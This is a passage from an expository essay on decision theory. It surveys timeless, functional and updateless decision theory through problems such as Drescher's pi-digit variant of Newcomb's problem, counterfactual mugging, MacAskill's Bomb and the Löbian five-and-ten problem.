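*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *G* for the graph and *x* for what she has observed. The formula contains itself because the agent chooses the output of the same function she uses to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between this function and whatever else computes it *subjunctive dependence*. The observation *x* is only an input to the function. The agent doesn't also condition on having seen *x*, whereas in the TDT formula she conditions on the rest of the universe.

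This makes a difference when you can see into both boxes. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates you looking at a full large box, and puts $1,000,000 there only if the simulated you takes that box alone. If you see the million, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, since you know that this brings $1,000 more. Agents who follow them find the large box empty whenever the prediction is right. Under FDT, setting your output for the observation "full" to "take both" also changes the simulation, so the large box would have been empty and you would have got $1,000. Setting it to "take one" gives $1,000,000, so FDT recommends taking only the large box. Parfit's hitchhiker is in much the same position once he is home, and FDT recommends paying. Schwarz thinks that taking both transparent boxes is rational, an objection that bears on which counterexamples should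 count.

### A choice that seems to control pi

Step 2 of the procedure calls for arrows to everything that "depends on" the agent's computation, but doesn't define the phrase. When the computer scientist Gary Drescher asked what it meant, Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if supposing various outputs for C lets you infer something new about D's output, given what you already know. In the clearest case, every possible output of C settles the output of D.

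Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, showed that this definition finds too many dependencies. In his example, the predictor picks an enormous number *i* at random and tells you what it is. You can't work out the *i*th digit of pi, so you give it a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor puts $1 million in the large transparent box if exactly one of these two statements is true:

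- On seeing the million, you would take only the large box.
- The *i*th digit of pi is zero.

The small box holds $1,000 as usual. If you take both boxes whenever the large one is empty, the results are:

| On seeing the million, you would | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Empty; you get $1,000 | Full; you get $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Full; you get $1,001,000 | Empty; you get $1,000 |

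You look and see the million, so you know that exactly one of the statements is true. It follows that the digit isn't zero if your computation outputs "one box" and is zero if it outputs "both". Because the digit follows from the output, it depends on your choice by Yudkowsky's definition, and TDT adjusts it whenever it adjusts the choice. The box then stays full under either option, so you take both for the extra $1,000. This is a mistake, because nobody has any choice about the digits of pi. Drescher makes the mistake more vivid by supposing that you badly want the digit to be zero, so you take both boxes to make it zero.

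An agent disposed to take one box on seeing the million has a 90% chance of finding it there, while an agent disposed to take both has a 10% chance. Their expected winnings are:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100  
Both: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

In the discussion of Drescher's post, Wei Dai represented the wish for a zero as a $1 billion bonus. This adds $100 million to both expectations, so the one-boxer's expectation is still $799,100 higher.

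One reader objected that everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes gets the money and the zero, so one should choose to be among them. Drescher replied that you can't join that group by choosing if taking both would have meant that the box was probably empty. This seems right, but it assumes that the contents of the box would have changed and the digit would have stayed the same. TDT was supposed to determine which of the two would have changed, but with Yudkowsky's definition it gives the opposite answer.

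### Repairing the graph

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs. One was to draw a graph showing which mathematical facts make others true. In this graph, your choice and the digit would together determine whether exactly one of the predictor's statements is true. Changing your choice would then change that fact but not the digit.

Drescher doubted that mathematical facts stand in such a relation. Deduction works in every direction. You can deduce the combined fact from the choice and the digit, but you can also deduce the digit from the choice and the combined fact. He asked what the arrows would mean and what would prevent them from running in a circle. He also wondered why anyone with a general method for mathematical counterfactuals would use it only to fill in TDT's graph. They could instead treat the whole situation as mathematics and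 ask directly whether taking one box would lead to the million.

Drescher had already proposed a similar rule. As *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes it, the agent picks the action that, by its own system of inference, implies the best outcome. Dai commented that his updateless theory basically asks the question directly. Such a rule has to exclude spurious proofs, in which "if I do this, that follows" is true only because the agent won't do it.

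Yudkowsky preferred his other repair, which was to distinguish facts learned by mathematical reasoning from facts learned by observation. You know that exactly one statement is true because you looked at a box. He would therefore represent the box as a physical effect of both the simulation and the digit. Changing your choice changes the simulation, which changes the box, but no arrow leads from the box back to the digit.

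Drescher replied that the distinction is hard to maintain. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, you learn a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. Conversely, the predictor could work out from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that there will be a million in the box, and tell you while your eyes are shut. You would then know about the money as a mathematical fact about how the universe unfolds.

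Yudkowsky then proposed a more specific rule:

Causal boundary rule: whenever your computation finishes running somewhere in your model of the world, treat the result as a physical event, and let everything else that follows from it follow causally

The simulation finished before you saw the money, so the rule puts a boundary around its result and doesn't let you reason back from the box to the digit. This partly answers the case of the closed eyes, because what matters is whether your computation has already run somewhere, regardless of how you learned the result. Yudkowsky observed that without such a rule, an agent could become "correlated" with the price of fish. Anyone could combine the agent's decision with the price, as the predictor did with the digit, and show the agent the result.

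Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked "a bit ad-hoc". Drescher again questioned the word "depends", because if the rule tells us to draw an arrow to whatever depends on the agent's decision, the arrows can't also define dependence. Yudkowsky answered that mathematical inferences, which run in both directions, should have their own part of the graph, with one-way physical arrows leading down from it. He hoped that this was a special case of something more elegant, but he had no such alternative to offer.

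Even with the right arrows, what TDT recommends can depend on what you expected of yourself. If you thought you were equally likely to take one box or both, seeing the million leaves the chance of a zero at 10%, and taking one box looks much better. But if you gave yourself only a 5% chance of taking one box, the million is strong evidence of a zero:

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 68%

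With the chance of a zero fixed at 68%, the box would be full 68% of the time if you took both and only 32% of the time if you took one. So you take both, as you expected. The EDT agent who takes $1 because she is sure she will is in the same kind of trap. FDT's formula avoids it by not conditioning on the million, which leaves the chance of a zero at 10%. But using that formula also requires drawing the graph correctly first.

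Another commenter suggested a simpler rule, which bans inferring one mathematical fact from another by way of a physical observation. A reply described a game in which following this rule costs you money. A hidden computation has the value 0, 1 or 2, and you choose a number from 0 to 2. Your result is the sum of the two, minus 3 if the sum is 3 or more. A result of 0, 1 or 2 wins you $1, $10 or $100, respectively. A perfect predictor foresees your choice, and a display shows the hidden value minus that predicted choice, plus 3 if the difference is negative.

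You can win $100 every time by choosing one more than the display, or 0 if it shows 2. If it shows 0, for example, you choose 1. The predictor foresaw this, so the hidden value must be 1, and the total is 2. An agent who obeys the ban learns nothing about the hidden value from the display. If all three values are equally likely, it can only guess, and wins $37 on average. Banning all inferences from observations to computations is therefore too strict, because some are worth making.

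### A piece of paper marked "Defect"

The causal boundary rule also helped with a problem that Yudkowsky hadn't meant to solve. In this problem, you are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an unknown Agent X, and a reliable informant tells you that you and X make the same move. Under the original definition of dependence, your move determines X's, so you should cooperate and get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. But X may be only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The informant could have simulated you, seen that you defect, and noticed that the paper matched.

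Under the boundary rule, your move should depend on how the match was discovered. If the informant compared two finished results, you should defect, because the match is a physical effect of both results and changing your move would only have made the report false. If you instead studied both players' code and proved that their outputs must be equal, without learning what they were, you should cooperate, because no computation has finished and there is no boundary to draw.

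Several commenters thought you should cooperate in either case. One argued that the report excludes every outcome in which the moves differ, which leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. EDT would reason this way, but it means treating the "Defect" written on the piece of paper as if it depended on you. Another commenter argued, more convincingly, that if you would cooperate on hearing the report, an honest informant could never give it to you when X is that piece of paper. Being disposed to cooperate would therefore do you no harm in that case, and it would help if X were a real copy. But this argument involves evaluating a response to the report before the report arrives, as an updateless rule does, and it depends on some assumption about what happens when the informant says nothing.

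### Opponents who only resemble you

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider an opponent who makes the same move as you 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the usual payoffs, the expected values are:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6  
Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Cooperating is the right choice here, as it is with any opponent who matches you more than 75% of the time. To give this answer, the graph needs arrows to the opponent's move from both your computation and a source of randomness. A program that searched the world for exact copies of itself would miss this opponent, treat the opponent's move as independent of its own, and defect.

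The opponent's rule at least refers to you, but other algorithms can correlate with yours without referring to it, and some agents act on a rough model of what you will do. Soares and Fallenstein raise both cases but have no account of how changing one computation's output should affect the others.

An opponent may respond to how you decide as well as what you decide. In a comment on the 2009 sketch, a reader described a contest in which you submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The other entrants follow TDT and have access to your code, but each is equally likely to face your program or another TDT program. If you submit a program that follows CDT, it will defect. A TDT entrant then calculates that cooperating yields 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, while defecting yields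 1 because the other TDT program will defect too. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6 from it. A TDT program would have got only 5.

Yudkowsky replied that TDT was meant for problems in which other agents respond to what you decide, while these agents respond to how your decision depends on theirs. That limit is legitimate, but it excludes many cases in which agents can read each other's code. He also suggested that the TDT entrants might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, to discourage such submissions. But this requires determining whose policy comes first, which he listed as another open problem.

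### When do two processes compute the same function?

Even when all copies are exact, TDT needs a way to tell whether two physical processes carry out the same computation. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, your copy might be written in another programming language, or someone might have scrambled its code to make it hard to recognise.

The two processes don't have to match step by step. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Gauss, who found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. A predictor could likewise foresee Andy's choice by a shortcut. The inputs can also differ. Suppose Andy is in a room with green walls and every simulated Andy is in a room of some other colour. If 999 in 1,000 of the simulated Andys take one box, the real Andy very probably will too. Strictly, these are different computations because their inputs differ, but Yudkowsky ignores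 this because the colour of the walls has no bearing on the reasons for choosing. *notes on can you control the past* goes further and distinguishes you "in all your glory" from your decision algorithm, a much smaller part of you that exists in many more places. A predictor who reasons accurately about what this algorithm will output counts as running it.

This makes it easier to find copies, but someone still has to decide which details to ignore. In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that there may be no fact about which choice is right. He imagined an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each answer, so the two compute different functions. If the sign has the reverse meaning there,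 they compute the same function in different notation. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct. MacAskill concluded that whether a predictor is running your decision function may also depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

One reply is that TDT doesn't need the two functions to be identical. Once you know how the calculators' displays are related, you can infer either one from the other, whatever the minus sign means. Likewise, it doesn't matter whether a predictor's machine prints "one" or "two" when it predicts that you will take one box, as long as you know which of them leads to the million. By Yudkowsky's original definition, the prediction depends on your computation in both cases. This reply deals with the minus sign, but it returns to the definition under which the digit of pi depended on your choice.

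## Choosing a policy before the evidence: updateless decision theory

TDT changes what an agent supposes about its own computation, but still lets it use everything it has observed about the rest of the world. In some problems, using those observations costs the agent money. The informal fix is to choose as you would have chosen before you looked. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai turned this into a rule, updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates options using the agent's prior beliefs, without updating them on its observations.

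### Paying for a bet you have lost

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, gave the standard example. Omega, a completely honest predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. You had never heard of this game, you will never meet Omega again, and paying brings you nothing. Yet before the toss, a disposition to pay was worth

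0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

while a disposition to refuse was worth nothing. Omega doesn't have to be infallible. Paying is the better policy as long as its predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay once they know the coin landed tails, though both would have promised to pay if Omega had asked early enough. A CDT agent cooperates only with copies made after it commits. Similarly, the overview *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that such an agent will promise to pay only before Omega scans it to run a simulation. An EDT agent will still promise after the scan if it hasn't seen the coin. A TDT agent also refuses to pay, because it takes the rest of the universe, including the coin, as given.

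A commenter on Nesov's post gave an everyday version of the case. A company is selling lottery tickets at your door for $100 each. Only two are left, and one wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Others agreed that you owe Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you have to go on living next to Bob, and he might have given you the winnings even if you were someone who would never have repaid him. Neither is true of Omega, so the intuition about Bob gives only limited support for paying Omega.

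### The rule as an algorithm

Dai imagines the agent as a program *S*. Its input *X* contains all its memories and everything it senses, and it has to return an output *Y*. The world is a larger program that calls *S* at certain points and uses whatever *S* returns. Since the agent may not know which program describes its world, it has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on, and preferences about how each of them runs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the rule in exact notation:

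UDT1: on input X, return the Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible *execution histories* E, each describing one way all the programs on the list might run. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X.

These consequences reach beyond the programs that call *S* directly. Another program may contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output as *S*, or only the first bit of that output. Choosing the output of *S* then determines that subroutine's output too. A predictor's simulation enters the calculation in this way, even if the predictor wrote it in another programming language.

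Under this formula, the agent never discards the worlds that its observations rule out. It uses its input only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. Paying on tails leaves it with nothing if the coin lands tails and $10,100 if it lands heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The agent pays because it still gives heads a weight of one half, even after seeing tails.

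Since *X* includes every memory, it doesn't matter when the agent learned of its situation. This helps the trading program that someone switched on with news of the virus already in its memory. Under UDT1, the news is part of the input, and the program evaluates "refuse on this input" by a prior that doesn't include the news. The program refuses, and a researcher who foresees this doesn't plant the virus.

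An agent that never updates might seem unable to learn anything. Dai answers this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability *p* that the ball will be red. It scores log₂ *p* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *p*) if it is white. There are 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten balls, all equally likely. Suppose the first ball was red, and consider what the agent should output on the input "red". Only half of the orders ever produce that input, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. The part of the expected score that depends on this output is

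½ × [4/9 × log₂ p + 5/9 × log₂(1 − p)]

which is highest at *p* = 4/9. This is the probability that someone who updated on the first ball would give. The orders that begin with a white ball add the same amount to the total whatever the agent says here, and the factor of ½ doesn't change which *p* is best. UDT1 therefore agrees with ordinary updating whenever the agent's response to an observation makes no difference in worlds where it observes something else.

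AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes the exceptions by drawing each problem as a tree with three kinds of points. At the first kind the player chooses, and at the second chance does. At the third, something reads the player's strategy and acts on it, whether or not the player has had to use that strategy yet. In a finite tree with only the first two kinds, a player who forgets nothing can update on what she sees and work backwards from the end without losing anything. Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the mugging all contain a point of the third kind.

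### Two copies that must differ

In 2010, Dai found a simple problem that UDT1 may get wrong. Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are copy 1. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If the choices differ, each copy gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

On input 1, UDT1 has to work out what returning A would imply about the output on input 2. If it implies that the other copy returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns B, so both options pay nothing. If each option instead implies that the other copy returns the opposite letter, both pay $10, and the agent breaks the tie by picking, say, A. The other copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing in this case too.

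Dai's repair, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies. In McAllister's notation, a policy *f* assigns an output to every possible input:

UDT1.1: find the policy f* that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f*(X)

Here M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows *f* on every input. With two inputs and two outputs, there are four policies:

| Policy | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
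|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

Both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, for instance by taking the first of the best policies on the list. They both choose f₃, so copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

One defender of the original rule replied that UDT1 can also win if copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A. Critics called this cheating, because it builds the right answer into M. The defender then showed that the copies win this game whenever M is certain, correct about what will happen, and correct about what would happen if one copy changed its output. But this result doesn't explain where the certainty would come from. M is supposed to work out the consequences of an output in any problem, and the description of this problem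 is symmetrical, so M can't use it to determine which copy will return B.

In a later discussion, one view was that the repair selects among equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither copy would gain by changing its choice alone. An example in *Updateless Decision Theory* fits this view. You see how a coin landed and ask for $10 or $20, and you get the money only if a simulation of you that saw the other side would have asked for the same sum. Both asking for $10 is an equilibrium, and so is both asking for $20. A UDT1 agent that treats its two answers as independent will ask for $10 if it thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to do so, while UDT1.1 always asks for $20.

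On the opposing view, the repair lets the agent reach good outcomes that it otherwise couldn't. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two players, in separate rooms, to press button 1 or button 2. The instructions may be the same or different. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so there is only one equilibrium and no need to choose between equilibria. Yet a version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove gets stuck. When it is told "press 1", it looks for a proof that obeying leads to a particular sum, but finds none because the sum may also depend on what it would do if told "press 2". UDT1.1 can prove that a policy of always obeying pays $500.

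This example settles the question for agents that rely on proofs. An agent that works with probabilities doesn't need a proof, and under UDT1 it will obey unless it thinks that obeying makes the other player likely to disobey. So which view is right depends on how one specifies M.

UDT1.1 also needs all the agents to share their code and their preferences. Dai posed a harder case in which two agents are identical except for what they want. If both choose C or both choose D, they get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Each agent prefers to be the one who chooses D, so both care how a common tie-breaking rule would settle the tie. Dai suspected that reasoning about linked outputs would never yield a fair agreement by itself, since it had failed even for two copies with the same goal.

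### Too many policies to search

Comparing complete policies is also impractically slow. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions ten times and receives one of two signals between each choice and the next. It may have to act in 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, or about 10³⁰⁸. If there is no limit on what the world may be like, there is no shortcut, because for any policy one can describe a world that rewards only that policy and punishes every other, even those that differ from it in a single situation.

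A ten-part series begun in 2024 takes this as the starting point for a version called UDT1.01. The agent still aims to act on a policy that looks good in advance, but it no longer seeks the best policy for every conceivable world. It considers only a class of worlds with enough structure for it to learn which kind it is in. The idea comes from learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs. To learn an arbitrary yes-or-no property of strings of 20 binary digits, you would need to see practically all 1,048,576 of them. If you know the property belongs to some small family, a few examples may be enough.

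In a world with predictors, the agent would have to learn who can predict it and how well, which commitments are beneficial, and when to leave a decision to its better-informed future self. This may look like a return to updating, but according to the series, UDT1.1 uses just as much information about the world and receives all of it at the start as part of the prior, with no account of where it came from. That criticism seems right, and it applies to nearly every worked example in this section, since each one specifies the predictor's behavior in advance.

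### The part Dai left open

All of UDT's recommendations depend on M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Like TDT, UDT relies on logical counterfactuals, because the agent has to form beliefs about how the world would run under outputs that it may never produce. Dai had no method for forming these beliefs and assumed one, because uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem. He also described taking an expected utility over the results as a temporary placeholder, since it was not clear that maximising expected utility is the right response to mathematical uncertainty. Dai also left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, which the rule requires.

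The smoking lesion shows how much UDT's answer depends on M. AlephNeil says that UDT smokes. In his account, the lesion has determined part of the agent's code before the agent gets to choose, but UDT selects the code from a clean slate, so it ignores the correlation. A reader replied that reframing the problem like this to get the right answer seemed like cheating. As far as the formula goes, the complaint is fair, because nothing in it prevents M from making cancer more probable on the supposition that *S* returns "smoke", and UDT would then abstain. This is a serious possibility, given that the overview describes UDT as closer to EDT than to CDT. According to Nate Soares, whom the overview quotes, Dai hopes for a method that conditions on the agent's output as EDT does, but within beliefs that are uncertain about mathematics.

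A similar question arises about predictors who know very little. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes one who relies only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor isn't running anything like your computation, so it is unclear whether the prediction would change with your output. A defender of functional decision theory might find a link, for example if 10% of Scots read a fairy tale as children that affects how both they and you reason about boxes. Supposing that your output were different would then mean supposing that theirs were too, but a shift of 10% may be too small to change the prediction. The defender can also accept that taking both boxes is right in this case, although many people who favour one box do so without asking how the predictor works.

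MacAskill concludes that without an account of such suppositions, FDT is closer to a "promissory note" than to a theory, and the same criticism applies to UDT. One reply is that CDT also takes its causal graph as given, but statisticians have methods for estimating causal structure from data, and Dai's proposal has no comparable method for M. Later attempts to supply one use proofs or probabilities.

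### Burning to death to save $100

Even if M worked perfectly, an agent following UDT would sometimes accept a certain loss. This can be sensible. Suppose Alice threatens to take revenge if Bob steals from her, and that a theft would cost her $10 and revenge another $50. Once Bob has stolen, she would let it go if she followed CDT. But if Bob always steals from people who let it go and steals only 1% of the time from people who don't, a policy of forgiving costs her $10 and a policy of revenge costs 60 cents on average. UDT allows policies like revenge because it drops standard game theory's requirement that a plan be optimal at every point from which play might continue, even points that the plan makes unlikely.

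MacAskill's Bomb pushes the same reasoning to an extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one. Otherwise, she left it empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

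MacAskill aims the case at FDT, which recommends the left box, and a policy that UDT chooses in advance can give the same answer. Let the loss of your life be worth *D* dollars. The expected costs, before the prediction, are

Take the left box even if you see a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × D  
Take the right box if you see a bomb: about $100

The first policy is cheaper unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the policy violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option with the most utility when you are certain what each option will bring. You can see the bomb, so there is no uncertainty left for an expected utility calculation to account for.

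Defenders compare the objection to a gambler's complaint about losing a bet he was almost certain to win. If a trillion trillion people of each kind faced the predictor, those who take the right box would all survive and pay $100 each. Those who take the left box would pay nothing, and about one of them would burn to death. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends taking the left box by citing the subjunctive dependence between the predictor and the agent.

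But the gambler can't take back his bet, and you can still walk away for $100. A defender has to say that the predictor sets a bomb for exactly those people who would walk away. This explains why it is good to be someone who takes the left box, but it doesn't obviously explain why you should take it now, when the predictor has already been wrong about you. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests presenting the choice as cooperation with your past self, like keeping a promise despite terrible consequences. This would make the practical advice less counterintuitive without changing it.

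The case also leaves out what the simulated you saw. If the simulation showed you an empty left box, you would take it, so the predictor would foresee "left" and set no bomb. Your response to a visible bomb would then have no effect on the prediction. The policy "left if it is empty, right if there is a bomb" would have an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $100, and UDT would recommend the right box when you see a bomb, as MacAskill does. The note matters for the same reason. If you might find a note saying "left", a note saying "right", or no note, you have eight policies to choose from, and the best one depends on which of these the predictor simulated. UDT recommends taking the left box with a bomb in it only if the simulated you also saw a bomb.

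### Caring about yourself in particular

If the simulation did see a bomb, then when you see one, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. A selfish person could reason that if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left box will kill her. She therefore takes the right box. Philosophers call preferences like hers *indexical* because they are defined in terms of "me".

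UDT can't represent such preferences. Its utility function ranks histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks which of several identical people is you. A UDT agent therefore has to care about its copies as it cares about itself. This may be acceptable in a machine whose designers can choose its values, but people seem to have indexical preferences, and a rule for people ought to allow for them.

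A defender of UDT can reply that these preferences change in a way that costs their owner something. Suppose someone is about to copy you, and copy 1 will be able to press a button that gives it $10 and takes $20 from copy 2. Beforehand, you have an even chance of finding yourself as either copy, so pressing is worth

0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5

to you, and you would bind yourself not to press. Once you find that you are copy 1, you want to press. Likewise, the selfish person in front of the bomb would have committed to the left box before she opened her eyes. But she made no such commitment, and given what she wants now, the right box is the rational choice. It is hard to answer her without showing that her preferences are themselves mistaken.

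She could instead adopt a utility function that counts only the copies who saw a bomb without having committed themselves. Under UDT, she should then take the right box. But a preference for everyone who fits that description isn't ordinary selfishness, and a person might reasonably hesitate before adopting it. She also couldn't make the change binding.

Similarly, someone facing Omega may care only about the world she is actually in, and give no weight to the self who would have received $10,000. A symmetrical version of the mugging is meant as an argument against this attitude. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays you $10,000 if you would have handed over $100 had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 either way, while people who never pay gain nothing. This is a good argument for paying in the symmetrical game, but an agent that follows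 EDT can pay there without caring about any unreal self, because its answer on heads is evidence of its answer on tails. It can still refuse in Nesov's original version.

### Whose prior?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two 0.5s in Nesov's calculation come from. By the time you hear about the coin, it has landed tails, so you may never have believed that heads had a 50% chance. The urn suggests that the agent has to disregard only the fact that differs between heads and tails. Evidence that would be the same whether the coin landed heads or tails, such as Omega's honest report that the coin is fair, affects the choice just as it would under ordinary updating. The agent also doesn't have to think that meeting Omega was likely. If worlds with such a game have a total prior probability of one in a billion, the expected gain from paying is a billionth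 of $4,950, which is still positive.

The prior matters more when different predictors respond to the same policy in opposite ways. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let *p* be the prior chance of meeting No-mega, and 1 − *p* the chance of meeting Omega. Paying is the better policy if

(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000

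which holds when *p* is below about 33%. Some people replied that you should forget No-mega, since Omega is the one standing in front of you. Under UDT, that reply isn't available, because ruling out No-mega on the strength of what you see is updating. A better one is that predictors who reward refusal are no more likely than predictors who reward payment, so the two roughly cancel. But this is the sort of convenient cancellation that Barrett distrusted in the case of Pascal's mugger, and here observation can't correct a prior that gets the balance wrong.

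Meacham's ur-priors would give everyone a common starting point if anyone could specify them. Dai's proposal allows the prior to be part of the agent's values instead. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent starts with preferences about how a list of programs should run. If what it wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, a probability for each program and a utility function for its histories are just a convenient way to write those preferences down. The probabilities then express how much the agent cares about each possible world, and the prior to use is its own. But someone who cares less than about a hundredth as much about the heads world as about the tails world will keep her $100, and UDT gives no grounds for calling her irrational.

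## Defining "what would happen" by proof

Dai's UDT did not specify how to work out what would follow from each output. If the agent and its world are both programs, mathematical proof is an obvious candidate. The informal fix is to take whichever action the agent can prove leads to the best result. A year after Dai's post, this fix had become an exact algorithm, but an agent that relies only on valid proofs can still choose a $5 bill over a $10 one.

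### An agent that searches for proofs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev keeps Dai's picture of a world program that calls the agent. The world returns a payoff *U*, the agent returns an action *A*, and the agent can read the code of both programs. It follows this rule:

Proof-based UDT: search for proofs of statements of the form "A = a → U = u", and take the action *a* with the highest *u* you find

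The proofs start from a standard set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic (PA), which is about whole numbers but can also express facts about programs. The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic, so a statement with an arrow is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world program calls the agent twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. Let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both. The agent can prove two statements just by reading the world program:

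A = 1 → U = 1,000,000  
A = 2 → U = 1,000

It therefore takes one box. Unlike TDT, it doesn't need a separate method for finding its copies, because a proof about the payoff must already account for them. Soares and Fallenstein apply a version of the rule to Retro Blackmail. The trading program and the researcher's simulation run the same code, so one can prove that refusing leads to a loss of zero. No such proof exists for paying, so the program refuses.

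As in TDT, all but one of the agent's options are impossible, and any "if" statement about an impossible option is true. For an agent that takes one box, "A = 2 → U = 0" and "A = 2 → U = 1 billion" are both true. The rule depends on the agent not proving statements like these before it chooses.

Slepnev's agent checks every proof up to a fixed length. Suppose it found a proof that taking both boxes pays 0, as well as the proof that it pays 1,000. Together, these imply that the agent doesn't take both boxes. Since anything follows from a false assumption, a few more steps would prove that taking both pays 1 billion. The agent would then take both boxes after proving that it wouldn't. This can't happen if the axioms are *sound*, meaning that they prove only truths.

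The argument works only if the length limit is high enough to include all these proofs, and the world program doesn't specify what the limit should be. An agent without a limit has to stop searching at some point, and it may stop after finding the wrong proof.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The world program pays whatever the agent takes. The agent works like this:

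1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)" in which *x* is greater than *y*.
2. If you find one, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

It seems that no such proof could exist. But one does, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "P is provable". Löb's theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then they also prove P. This is surprising because you would expect sound axioms to prove that implication for every P, not only for the statements they prove outright.

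*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses Löb's theorem to show how two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement is provable, so both programs cooperate.

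The same reasoning leads to a bad result in the five-and-ten problem. Let P be the statement "A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and takes the $5.
3. The world then pays 5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true as well, because its left side is false.
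5. P is therefore true. Since this reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, PA can carry it out too, and so proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is a *spurious counterfactual*. It is formally valid, but it is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the agent has made no logical error.

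Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example toward the $5 by making the agent take it whenever its search succeeds. If the agent instead acted on the first pair of payoffs it could prove, whatever they were, its choice would depend on the order of the search. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out that the argument then also requires the agent to know that order. Otherwise the same steps would also prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

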